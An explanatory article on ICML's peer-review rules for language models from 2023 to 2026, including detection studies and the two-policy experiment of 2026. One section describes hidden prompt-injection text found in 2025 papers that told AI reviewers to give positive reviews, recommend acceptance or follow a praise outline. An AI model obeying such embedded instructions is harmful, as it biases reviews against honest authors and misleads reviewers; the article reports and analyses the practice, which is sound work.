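# ICML's rules on language models in peer review, and how they have been enforced

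## How ICML reviews papers, and its rules on language models from 2023 to early 2025

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly academic conference and one of the largest in its field. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people attending in person when the 43rd conference opened in Seoul in July 2026. The conference also publishes papers. Computer scientists submit full papers to conferences, and an acceptance often carries at least as much prestige as a journal article, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The study's authors include the four people who ran ICML's reviewing that year.

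ICML chooses its papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and advise on whether to accept it. Since early 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the organisers have also had to decide how reviewers may use large language models (LLMs), systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that can read a paper and write fluent text about it. The organisers have changed their rules on this several times.

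### From submission to decision

Authors submit papers through OpenReview, a website that handles reviewing for many conferences. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities.

In 2025, according to ICML's instructions to reviewers, authors had until 30 January to upload a full paper. Reviewers "bid" on the abstracts they felt able to judge, and the organisers used the bids, among other things, to assign papers in the first half of February. Reviewers then had four weeks to write their reviews. The form asked them to summarise the paper, say whether the evidence supported its claims, state which proofs and experiments they had checked, relate the work to earlier research, and recommend a decision on a five-point scale from "reject" to "strong accept". Authors replied in late March and early April. Reviewers could then revise their reviews, and they discussed the paper privately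 with the area chair. Decisions went out on 1 May.

An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers. Area chairs recruit extra reviewers, monitor the quality of the reviews, weigh them against the authors' reply and write a "meta-review" that recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML told authors in 2025 that the text of the reviews is what eventually matters, and area chairs do not simply average the scores. This is one reason it matters whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and the program chairs, the researchers who run one year's ICML and set its reviewing rules, make the final decisions. In 2026 there were four program chairs, 251 senior area chairs, 1,728 area chairs and 17,886 reviewers.

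The organisers reject some papers early for breaking a rule, whatever their scientific merit. This is called desk rejection. The usual grounds include visible author names and having the same paper under review elsewhere. The chairs have discretion over whether to desk-reject a paper. In 2025 they required every research paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society, then decided not to desk-reject papers that lacked one.

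### Reciprocal reviewing

All of this depends on a supply of willing reviewers, and submissions have grown very fast.

| Year | Submissions | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,538 | 1,827 |
| 2024 | 9,473 | 2,610 |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 |

The 2026 figures are ICML's own. The 2025 figures come from an official email quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, and match those in *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, a page on the independent statistics site Paper Copilot. The thread is the only source for the 2024 figure, but that figure is consistent with the 28% growth from 2024 to 2025 reported in the email. The 2025 total excludes desk-rejected papers, while the 2026 total includes 743 "position papers", which argue for a view about the field and go through a separate track. Growth from 2025 to 2026 was therefore probably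 somewhat less than a doubling.

In 2025 ICML began requiring each submission to name at least one qualified author, called a reciprocal reviewer, who would review other people's papers for the conference. Anyone with four or more submissions also had to review. To qualify, an author needed research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and primary authorship of at least two peer-reviewed papers in a related venue. Position papers were exempt, as were submissions with no qualified authors and those whose qualified authors were all already serving as area chairs or in other organising roles.

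Under this requirement, a submission that named nobody risked desk rejection, as did the papers of a reviewer who missed the deadline or handed in "highly insufficient or inappropriate reviews". The 2026 program chairs kept the arrangement and stated the penalty more bluntly. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues wrote that if a reviewer or area chair failed in their duties, all of that person's papers might be desk-rejected.

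Reciprocal reviewing gives ICML leverage over its reviewers that a journal seldom has, because many of them have submitted papers of their own. But desk-rejecting a reviewer's paper also penalizes co-authors who had no part in the bad review. Some people review because their submission had to name a reviewer. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer in 2026 and allowed nobody a lighter load. Kim and colleagues count 90,822 reviews from 17,310 reviewers outside the position track that year, or a little over five each.

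### The rules for reviewers, 2023 to 2025

ICML's first rule on language models, in 2023, applied to authors. The call for papers banned text generated by an LLM unless it was part of a paper's experiments. After many authors asked what this meant, the program chairs published a clarification. *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* allowed authors to use a model to edit or polish sentences they had written themselves, but not to produce the text. The chairs acknowledged that they were being cautious. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and nobody had settled who owned its output or whether that output counted as new work. The chairs also said they would not run detection software, because it was hard to tell whether a model had produced a given passage, and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern about it.

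ICML's 2023 tutorial for reviewers set a similar rule. They could use a language model to "copy edit or modify the language" of a review, but not to generate the full review, which ICML compared to having another person do the work and signing it oneself. Reviewers also could not upload any part of a paper to an LLM service that stores what users type and may reuse it, as many do.

A reviewer could run a model on their own computer, ask it to list a paper's weaknesses, and write up the list in their own words without breaking either condition as worded. But the tutorial said that the review had to express the reviewer's own opinion, which a strict reader could have taken to prohibit this.

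In 2024, ICML loosened its rule for authors. Its call for papers now allowed them to use LLMs as a general-purpose writing aid, provided that they took full responsibility for the result and did not list a model as an author. The public instructions for reviewers had no equivalent of the explicit 2023 rule. ICML's page for reviewers explained the review form question by question but did not mention language models. The call for papers forbade reviewers to share privileged information or use it for anything other than reviewing, and ICML's *Publication Ethics* page required them to keep everything about a submission confidential, but neither page connected these duties with LLMs. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded that pasting a paper into ChatGPT counted as sharing it. None of the three pages gave guidance on whether a model could help write the review.

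In 2025, ICML declared the use of generative AI in reviewing "strictly prohibited". Reviewers could not use such tools to write their reviews, or enter any content from a submission or review into one. This ruled out the copy-editing that ICML had allowed two years earlier, because a reviewer's own draft is content from a review. The instructions listed AI use alongside collusion and the misuse of confidential information as breaches of ethical conduct, and ICML could reject offenders' own submissions. Authors could still use language models in their writing and research.

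ICML gave two reasons for the ban in that year's FAQ. The first was confidentiality. Reviewers may use unpublished papers only for reviewing, and entering one into a chatbot sends it to an outside company. The second was that authors are owed a review by a fellow researcher who has "read, understood, and evaluated" the paper, and ICML held that automatically generated reviews damage its credibility.

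The concerns about confidentiality and judgement apply to different uses. Confidentiality depends on where the text goes, so a model on the reviewer's own machine does not threaten it, and arguably neither does a service that keeps no data. The concern about judgement applies wherever the model runs, and ICML said explicitly that it applied to local models too. But it depends on what the reviewer asks the model to do, and fixing the grammar of a finished review does not require the model to judge the paper. Neither reason therefore seems to apply to at least one use that the 2025 rule forbade, polishing one's own text with a local model. ICML may have chosen a total ban because it is easier to state than a list of permitted tasks, though it did not say so.

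Kim and colleagues surveyed other venues' rules for 2025 and 2026 and found bans similar to ICML's at several, including the computer vision conferences ICCV 2025 and CVPR 2026. Others were less strict. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, let reviewers use a model in 2025 to understand concepts better, and ICLR 2026 mainly asked reviewers to disclose any use and take responsibility for the result. ICML's ban was still in force in July 2025, when hidden instructions to AI reviewers were discovered in papers.

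### How many reviews involve a language model

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), by Weixin Liang, Zachary Izzo and colleagues, gave the first widely cited estimate of LLM use in peer reviews. It estimated that LLMs could have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text, depending on the conference. The method treats a body of reviews as a mix of human and model text, and uses word frequencies from known samples of each to find the share of model text that makes the observed words most likely. It does not classify individual reviews. The sample covered ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, a robotics conference and a language processing conference, but not ICML. Later writers sometimes restate the result as "up to 17% of reviews", but the figure is a share of text.

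*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same technique to individual reviews and counted a review as LLM-assisted if its α was above 15%. At the latest ICLR it studied, 26.65% of reviews passed that threshold, almost double the share a year earlier, compared with only 3.31% of papers. The 26.65% could be too high or too low, because a single review provides little text for estimating α, and the method may miss reviews written with Claude or Gemini because its reference sample of model writing came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The paper's wider data include ICML 2025 reviews, but the 26.65% covers only ICLR. Research of this kind relies mainly on ICLR because ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, whereas ICML publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

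Pangram Labs, a company that makes a classifier of AI-generated text, estimated that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). "Fully AI-generated" is a narrower category than Sharma and colleagues' "assisted", so the two numbers do not show that AI use fell. Facing complaints about such reviews, ICLR's organisers said they would use detection tools only to pick out suspect ones for area chairs to check.

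The newest figures come from ICML's 2026 conference, which replaced the ban with two policies. Policy A bars reviewers from using language models, and Policy B lets them use models to understand a paper and polish a review but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram's classifier, which labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. They drew 100 reviews from each of eight combinations of paper and reviewer policy and reweighted the results to represent all the reviews. The classifier labelled 52.2% of reviews human-written for papers under Policy A (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%) and 37.0% for papers under Policy B (31.3% to 42.7%). If papers in both groups received about the same number of reviews each, it would label roughly 57% of ICML's 2026 reviews AI-generated or mixed.

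The same team also ran an anonymous survey in July 2026. Of the 1,311 reviewers who answered, 50.5% said they had used an LLM at some point in their reviewing. The share was 22.5% among those under Policy A and 91.5% among those under Policy B. Most users said they had used it to polish their own text (73.8%) or to help them understand the paper (66.5%).

Under Policy A, the classifier detected signs of a model's involvement in about 48% of reviews, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted to it. Some of the gap probably comes from the survey. Only about 7% of the year's reviewers took part, and the organisers excluded everyone they had already caught. Winners of ICML's top award for reviews made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers. People may also be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously. As for the classifier, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested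 five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often label a human review as machine-written when a model has only polished it. Polishing also breaks Policy A, but it is very different from letting a model review the paper, and a Pangram label doesn't show which happened.

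## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers, found in papers in July 2025

In July 2025, journalists and researchers reported that some papers, including at least one accepted by ICML, contained hidden text asking language models for a favourable review. A reviewer who uploads a paper to a model also uploads any text that human readers cannot see. The model may follow instructions in that text, because models do not reliably distinguish a document's content from instructions addressed to them. Inserting text to manipulate a model in this way is called prompt injection.

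### How the practice came to light

The idea had been public for more than half a year. In his blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, traced it to two sources from late 2024: a November social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, and a paper of 2 December by Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), *Are We There Yet?*, on the risks of using language models in peer review. Gelman thought that both were meant to expose the weakness, not to cheat. That is clearly true of the paper, but Lorraine's post is harder to classify. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, Lorraine addressed authors who had received harsh reviews from "LLM-powered reviewers" and suggested "hiding some extra guidance for the LLM in your paper". Some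 readers may have followed this advice.

The wider public learned of the practice on 1 July 2025 from Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025). Its reporters found hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the website arXiv, mostly in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and the University of Washington. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported that it had found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's number of institutions is probably higher because it counted the institutions of all authors, while Nikkei Asia counted only those of lead authors.

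Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, made the most detailed public study of the hidden instructions. On 7 July he searched arXiv for phrases typical of them and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei Asia had found. He sorted the instructions into four types in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026).

| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
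|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A review that followed a detailed outline | 3 |

The outlines listed strengths for the model to praise and limited its criticism to small, easily fixed faults. Papers of the same type used nearly identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied from one another.

Lin describes 18 as a lower bound. A hidden instruction helps authors most in the version they send to reviewers, and they can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Conferences do not open their submission systems to outsiders, so Lin could find only instructions that authors had left in the public version. A search for known phrases would also miss instructions worded differently. Gelman noted that some authors uploaded versions without the instructions after the news broke, but arXiv keeps the earlier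 versions available.

Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint sites, covering the social sciences, psychology, biology and medicine, and found no hidden instructions. The practice may not have spread beyond computer science, or it may take technical knowledge that is more common there. His count does not show how common hidden instructions were among papers submitted to conferences. Gelman pointed out that the conferences could easily find out by searching the papers they had received, and he urged ICML and NeurIPS to do so.

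### The authors' responses and the papers bound for ICML

An associate professor at KAIST, whose paper was due to be presented at ICML 2025, was among the first to respond. The professor told Nikkei Asia that inserting the hidden text was "inappropriate", because it encouraged positive reviews even though reviewers were not allowed to use AI, and that the paper would be withdrawn. KAIST said that it had not known about the text, did not tolerate it, and would draw up guidelines on the use of AI.

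The National University of Singapore also withdrew a paper from peer review and said it would handle the matter under its misconduct policies, according to The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025), which did not name the venue reviewing the paper. In the United States, the Stevens Institute of Technology confirmed that a paper co-authored by one of its faculty contained hidden instructions and said it was reviewing the case. A professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, who had co-authored two of the papers, told Gelman that a co-author had added the instructions without his knowledge. Wu (2025) reported the Stevens and Dalhousie responses in the Washington Post article *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*.

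Lin's list includes the first version of *GL-LowPopArt* (2025), a paper on statistical estimation posted on 3 June 2025. Its authors noted on arXiv that ICML 2025 had accepted it as a "spotlight", a distinction for selected papers. The paper appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, another machine learning conference, which would fit a withdrawal from ICML. Nikkei Asia did not name the paper that the KAIST professor was withdrawing, so this could be that paper or a second one.

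The dates of the other preprints do not show where their authors had submitted them. Half of the 18 first appeared on arXiv in May or June 2025, after ICML had announced its decisions. Their hidden text could have been left over from an ICML submission or meant for the reviewers of a later conference. Only ICML could check what its reviewers had received.

### ICML's statement of 11 July 2025

ICML responded on 11 July by adding a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page that calls it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden instruction intended to obtain a favourable review from a language model. The attempt to subvert peer review is misconduct even if no model follows the instruction.

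ICML considered the hidden text misconduct, although it had banned reviewers from using language models that year and the text could therefore affect only reviewers who were already breaking the rules. It compared the hidden text to an author offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to accept bribes.

A reviewer who takes a bribe knows what the author wants in return, whereas a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know that the author is influencing the answer. If anything, this difference counts against the author, because an honest reviewer can refuse a bribe but not an instruction they haven't seen. The comparison is only meant to show that one person's breach does not excuse another's, and the difference does not affect that point. Hidden instructions can also harm people who have broken no rule, namely other authors whose papers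 are competing for acceptance.

ICML made an exception for hidden text that authors include to detect whether reviewers are using language models. Hidden text can therefore be misconduct or legitimate, depending on its purpose. The main evidence of that purpose is usually the instruction in the text.

The organisers learned of the problem after they had decided which papers to accept. In what they called a preliminary investigation, they found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers. ICML did not give an exact number, name the papers, explain how it had searched or report how many rejected submissions contained such text. Even ten cases would have been about 0.3% of the 3,260 papers accepted that year, though the search may have missed some.

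ICML did not desk-reject any of the papers it had identified. The conference was about a week away, the authors had probably arranged their travel, and the organisers judged rejection too severe. They contacted the authors and reported them to the ICML Oversight Committee and the ICML Board. ICML does not appear to have announced what either body decided.

Travel arrangements are a good reason to let people attend, but not obviously a reason to keep a paper in the published proceedings, and ICML did not explain why attendance and publication had to go together. It also did not say whether it had checked the reviews of these papers for signs that a model had followed the instructions. A better argument for leniency, which ICML did not use, is that its *Publication Ethics* page did not mention hidden instructions until 11 July, more than five months after the submission deadline, though few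 authors can have believed that ICML would approve of them.

### Were the instructions a trap for lazy reviewers?

Some authors apologised, but a Waseda professor who had co-authored one of the papers defended the hidden text, telling Nikkei Asia that it was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The professor argued that many conferences forbid reviewers to have AI evaluate papers, and that including text normally only an AI can read is a way to check whether they comply.

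In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), the Blog of the American Philosophical Association interviewed an author who had started hiding instructions after receiving a review that appeared to be machine-written. The author recalled that this reviewer recommended rejection and never answered follow-up questions, while the other two leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not bring in another reviewer, and the paper was rejected. The author could not prove that a model had written the review, but was fairly confident of it.

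Lin disputes the trap defence, arguing that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, for example by telling the model to review a completely different paper. The instructions in all 18 papers told the model to do something that would help the papers' authors.

The hidden instructions would also have made poor traps. People write positive reviews too, so an author who received one would have had no evidence of model use to show the organisers, and little reason to complain. The three papers with detailed outlines come closest to working as traps, since an author might recognise the listed points in a review. But a trap doesn't need an instruction to play down the paper's weaknesses.

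Another defence is that hidden instructions protect researchers from reviewers who use AI. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, told the news site The Register that his first reaction to the practice was that it was "brilliant", because reviewers who use AI are not playing fair either. He argued that a negative review from a chatbot amounts to an algorithm damaging a researcher's career. Smithsonian magazine reports that Poisot had himself received a review that still contained a chatbot's introductory line, "Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure". On this view, the hidden text may favour the author because its purpose is self-defence, whether or not it catches anyone.

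Self-defence is a flawed justification because authors hide these instructions before knowing whether any reviewer will use a model, and they ask for praise whatever the paper's quality. If an instruction works, the model's review is biased in the author's favour, and the author still doesn't get the fair human review they were owed. Gelman told Wu that he understood why authors who suspect their reviewers of cheating would want to cheat back, but he still called the practice "disgraceful" on his blog.

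How serious an offence this is remains debatable. In the first version of his paper, from 8 July 2025, Lin called the practice a new form of "research misconduct". In the published version he called it a "questionable research practice", a milder category, because he did not want to assume bad intent. Some authors may have naively copied a line that was circulating. He would reserve the stronger term for demonstrable deception that materially affected an editorial decision. ICML's definition is stricter because it requires intent but no effect. A request for a positive review seems to me sufficient evidence of intent by whoever added the text, but much weaker evidence of intent by the co-authors.

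Experiments by Ye and colleagues, among others, show that hidden instructions can raise the scores language models give to papers. In Lin's tests, however, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. These experiments do not establish that hidden instructions changed any decision at ICML 2025.

### The 2026 rule

ICML wrote the prohibition into its rules for the 2026 conference before authors submitted. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids "any attempts at prompt injection", which it defines as inserting specially crafted text into a paper to manipulate language models, for instance to obtain a favourable review. The 2026 rules also allowed some reviewers to use a model to help them understand a paper. Hidden text could therefore mislead a reviewer who was following the rules, which further weakens the argument that it affects only those who break them.

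ICML can desk-reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". This penalty is much heavier than any ICML imposed in 2025. ICML also keeps a list of people found to have broken its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences or journals that ask.

The program chairs called these "cascading desk rejections". Agarwal and colleagues explained that one offending paper can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors. If a professor has ten submissions with ten different students, and one student hides an instruction in one of them, ICML could reject all ten. The other nine students would lose their papers over something they had no part in and could not have prevented. The chairs said this places an additional responsibility on the leaders of research groups, and urged them to be vigilant about the papers they put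 their names to.

There is a case for holding co-authors responsible even if they did not know about the hidden text. An organiser usually cannot tell which author added a line to a shared file, and if ignorance were a defence, senior co-authors would have a reason not to check. But the Dalhousie professor's account, if accurate, describes someone whom the rule would punish for another person's decision. The rule allows ICML to reject the papers but does not require it to, so the outcome depends largely on the chairs.

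ICML told reviewers that its program chairs and integrity chairs would run software to detect prompt injection. It told reviewers who suspected prompt injection to report the paper and review the rest of it as normal. On 14 February 2026, two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise papers whose hidden text was meant "merely" to detect reviewers' use of language models. This restored an exception from 2025 that the new rules had not stated explicitly. By then the organisers were also using hidden text for this purpose.

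ICML does not appear to have reported any rejection under the 2026 rule against prompt injection. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced 497 desk rejections in March, but these were for reviewers' breaches. The author whom the APA's blog interviewed said that another major conference, which the blog does not name, had desk-rejected one of the author's submissions for "scientific misconduct" because it contained a hidden instruction. The conference's policies had not explicitly prohibited hidden instructions, and the author had added the text without consulting the co-authors.

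## The two-policy system of ICML 2026

For 2026, ICML replaced its 2025 ban on language models in peer review with two policies that ran side by side. Authors decided whether reviewers could make limited use of a language model on their paper, and reviewers said which policy they preferred. The program chairs announced the system on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the full-paper deadline.

### Why the chairs gave up a single rule

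According to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the chairs agreed from the start that reviewers must not have a model evaluate a paper or write a review, but they were open to models that help a reviewer understand a paper or polish a finished review. Several senior researchers then contacted them. Some thought a complete ban was unrealistic, while others stressed that delegating reviewing to models produces worse reviews and erodes authors' trust in the process. The chairs concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community.

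The best argument for having two policies is one of the chairs' stated goals, which was to respect authors who object to their unpublished work going into a chatbot. A single rule allowing limited use could have answered both complaints, but it would have given authors no say in this.

The chairs ran two anonymous surveys in November 2025. They sent the first to 1,100 randomly chosen ICML 2025 reviewers and received 150 replies. It offered two policies that both allowed some use of language models, but the stricter one barred reviewers from giving submissions to them. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the chairs sent a second survey to 500 other reviewers with a ban as one of the two choices, and received 74 replies.

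About 40% of the second group strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred permission. About half would have required the ban for their own papers. With a sample of 74, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points, which is too large to tell which camp was larger. The margin also does not account for the 85% who did not reply, who may have felt less strongly.

ICML soon had better data than the survey. Kim and colleagues report that authors required the ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, far below the half that the survey suggested. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred permission and 49.9% accepted either. The survey questions were not identical to the real choices, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap among authors. Opponents of language models may have been more likely to answer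 the survey, or authors may have become more flexible once the choice bound them and their co-authors. Either way, enough people favored each policy that a single rule would have been unpopular.

The surveys also influenced what the more permissive policy would allow. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model to polish their own text, by far the most popular use, followed by clarifying concepts and searching for related work. About 40% said that losing help with their writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing, a serious concern for a conference that needed almost 18,000 reviewers.

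### What each policy allowed

Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. ICML made an exception for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers, which increasingly have models built in. Policy B allowed some uses of language models in reviewing and forbade others.

| Allowed under Policy B | Forbidden under Policy B |
|---|---|
| Putting the paper into a "privacy-compliant" model | Putting it into any other model |
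| Asking clarifying questions about the paper and its background | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Finding related work and overlaps with it | Asking about the paper's quality, significance, strengths or weaknesses |
| Polishing the final review | Asking for key points, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review |

A model counted as privacy-compliant if its provider did not train on users' data and limited how long it kept that data. Company and university subscriptions, consumer accounts whose owners had opted out of training, and models running on the reviewer's own machine all qualified. ICML admitted that this was an oversimplification.

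In ICML's example of good practice, a reviewer uses a language model while reading the paper to explain the mathematics and explore related work. The reviewer then works without the model to write the summary, strengths and weaknesses, overall judgement and questions for the authors, and uses it again only to polish the text.

Summarising was the most popular use in the surveys after the three that ICML allowed. The chairs forbade it because they wanted to keep human assessment central to reviewing. They did not explain how the ban would do this, but ICML's review form asks reviewers to summarise the paper as they understand it, which gives authors and area chairs some evidence that the reviewer understood the paper. Polishing is less of a threat to a reviewer's judgement because it happens after the reviewer has reached it. However, a reviewer who asks a model to clarify each section in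 turn will end up with something close to the forbidden summary without requesting one.

Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole main text and were responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything a model had made up. The ICML review form required them to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy, and included a warning that a breach could lead to the desk rejection of their own papers. ICML banned all reviewers of position papers from using language models for reviewing.

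ICML's written instructions to area chairs were stricter, prohibiting generative AI "in any form". Yet Kim and colleagues, who include the program chairs, write that area chairs received no specific guidance on language models. ICML edited the instructions during the reviewing period, so it may have added the prohibition late, or Kim and colleagues may have overlooked it. Many area chairs did not know of the prohibition or did not follow it. Of the 160 who answered the July survey, 75 had used a model for their duties, most often to polish their writing or to combine the views of several reviewers.

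### How ICML matched papers with reviewers

If an author requires Policy A for a paper, ICML will send it only to reviewers working under that policy, which bars them from using language models. In return, the author and any co-authors who are reviewers must be willing to follow Policy A when they review. The chairs reported that survey respondents universally saw this condition as fair.

David allows Policy B for his paper and would prefer it as a reviewer. His paper can go to reviewers under either policy. ICML's matching algorithm tries to respect his preference as a reviewer, but ICML may assign him Policy A because some of the papers that suit his expertise may require it. The policy he receives applies to every paper he reviews.

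In practice, ICML did not have to overrule people like David. Agarwal and colleagues reported in March 2026 that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had been assigned Policy A. This was possible because 8,387 reviewers had accepted either policy. One Policy A paper was enough to put a reviewer's whole batch under the ban, so only 912 of them ended up under Policy B. Overall, 63% of reviewers worked under Policy A, though only 16% of those asked had preferred it, so the new system was much closer to the old ban than its name suggests.

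ICML told reviewers only which policy applied to them, and did not tell area chairs which policy applied to any paper or reviewer. Area chairs had to treat all reviews alike and take them at face value, even if they suspected that a model was involved. The secrecy stopped area chairs from discounting a review because the reviewer was allowed to use a model, but an area chair who noticed a model's style in a review could not tell whether the reviewer had broken a rule. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, found the arrangement "somewhat confusing". He handled 16 papers, and ICML desk-rejected one of them because of its author's conduct as a reviewer.

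### The randomised comparison

The chairs had said they would assign some policies at random, to check whether one group of reviewers gave systematically higher scores and to learn which policy worked better. Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026.

In the first comparison, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and switched a random 10% to Policy A. The switched papers went only to Policy A reviewers, while the rest could go to reviewers under either policy.

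| Average per paper | Switched to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and rated quality were statistically significant, and both were small. Longer reviews tend to get better ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

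The second comparison randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who had accepted either one and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B. It then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Policy B reviewers wrote 199 characters more on average, but their scores, confidence and rated review quality were almost identical to those of Policy A reviewers. The small quality advantage in the first comparison may therefore have come from the reviewers rather than the policy, because in that comparison papers left under Policy B could also go to reviewers who had asked for it.

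These results show that the choice of policy made little difference to the average paper. They are weaker evidence about the effect of language models, because many reviewers under Policy A used them anyway. Among the randomised reviewers, the Pangram classifier labelled 48.2% of reviews human-written under Policy A and 35.4% under Policy B, a gap of 13 points. If the policy changed the behaviour of about one reviewer in eight, and using a model raised those reviewers' scores by half a point, the average would rise by about 0.06, too little for the experiment to detect reliably with its margin of error of about 0.07. The gap in use may be wider than 13 points, because a text classifier cannot detect that a reviewer used a model only to understand the paper. A wider gap would make a large undetected effect less likely.

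In the July survey, 76.2% of reviewers who used models said that a model had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said it had saved them time. Area chairs' ratings offer little evidence that reviews improved, though they measure how good a review looked to an area chair and not whether its criticisms were correct. The experiment did not measure time. If models do save reviewers time without making reviews worse, that would be a good reason to prefer Policy B.

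### Enforcing Policy B

The chairs conceded before the conference that they could not realistically enforce parts of their system. For the privacy condition, for example, they said they would trust reviewers to comply, as they had always trusted them with confidential papers. They also accepted that, because reviewers could polish their text with a model, detecting a model's style in a review would no longer show that anyone had broken a rule. They planned to rely on faults that are punishable whatever their cause, such as invented content and very poor reviews.

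They were more hopeful about Policy A, because most of the people under it would have volunteered. Pangram's results give this some support. It labelled 59.0% of reviews human-written among reviewers who had asked for Policy A, compared with 47.4% among those who had accepted either policy and received A. But even in the first group, many reviews showed apparent signs of a language model.

In the July survey, 36.5% of Policy B reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use. Many also reported uses that ICML had not addressed.

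| Use reported by Policy B reviewers | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding, evaluating or responding to authors' replies | 15.3% | Not addressed |
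| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |

Reviewers who acknowledged questionable uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limits lay. Such uncertainty is plausible for technical checks. A reviewer who asks a model whether a proof is correct could call this understanding the paper, but if the model finds an error, it has identified a weakness. Even an anonymous survey could not establish whether reviewers had respected the privacy condition, because most named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the product's name does not reveal the reviewer's settings.

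A researcher who chose Policy B and won ICML's top award for reviewers describes this kind of checking in the blog post *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*. The researcher used a model to check whether a paper's results were comparable with those of the methods it claimed to beat, which meant tracing details through appendices and cited papers. These checks exposed unfair comparisons several times. Authors would probably want a careful reviewer to do this, but it is hard to separate from asking a model about a paper's weaknesses.

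The same researcher had a paper rejected after a review that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several factually wrong, and gave the lowest possible score with full confidence. The researcher believed a model had helped write the review but had no proof. The post argues that a model makes a careful reviewer somewhat better and a careless or hostile one much worse, and that organisers should therefore remove bad reviewers and stop arguing about tools.

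If that were right, the quality of reviews should vary more under Policy B. Kim and colleagues found that area chairs' ratings had the same standard deviation, 0.54, in both groups of papers. This is weak evidence against the argument, because averaging the ratings for each paper hides some of the variation and a careless reviewer may ignore Policy A anyway.

### ICLR's rules, and ICML 2027

ICLR's 2026 rule required reviewers and area chairs to disclose their use of language models, and did not list permitted tasks. Having a model write a whole review did not in itself break the rule, but reviewers could have their own submissions rejected if the review contained falsehoods or if they had exposed a confidential paper. Under this rule, ICLR does not have to separate clarification from judgement, as ICML does. However, authors cannot refuse the use of models in reviewing their papers, and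 the rule depends on reviewers admitting what they did.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires more for 2027. Anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Authors will not see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. Reviewers commit misrepresentation if they write the original assessment with a model or if their final review differs substantially from it. The penalties include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers and limits on future submissions.

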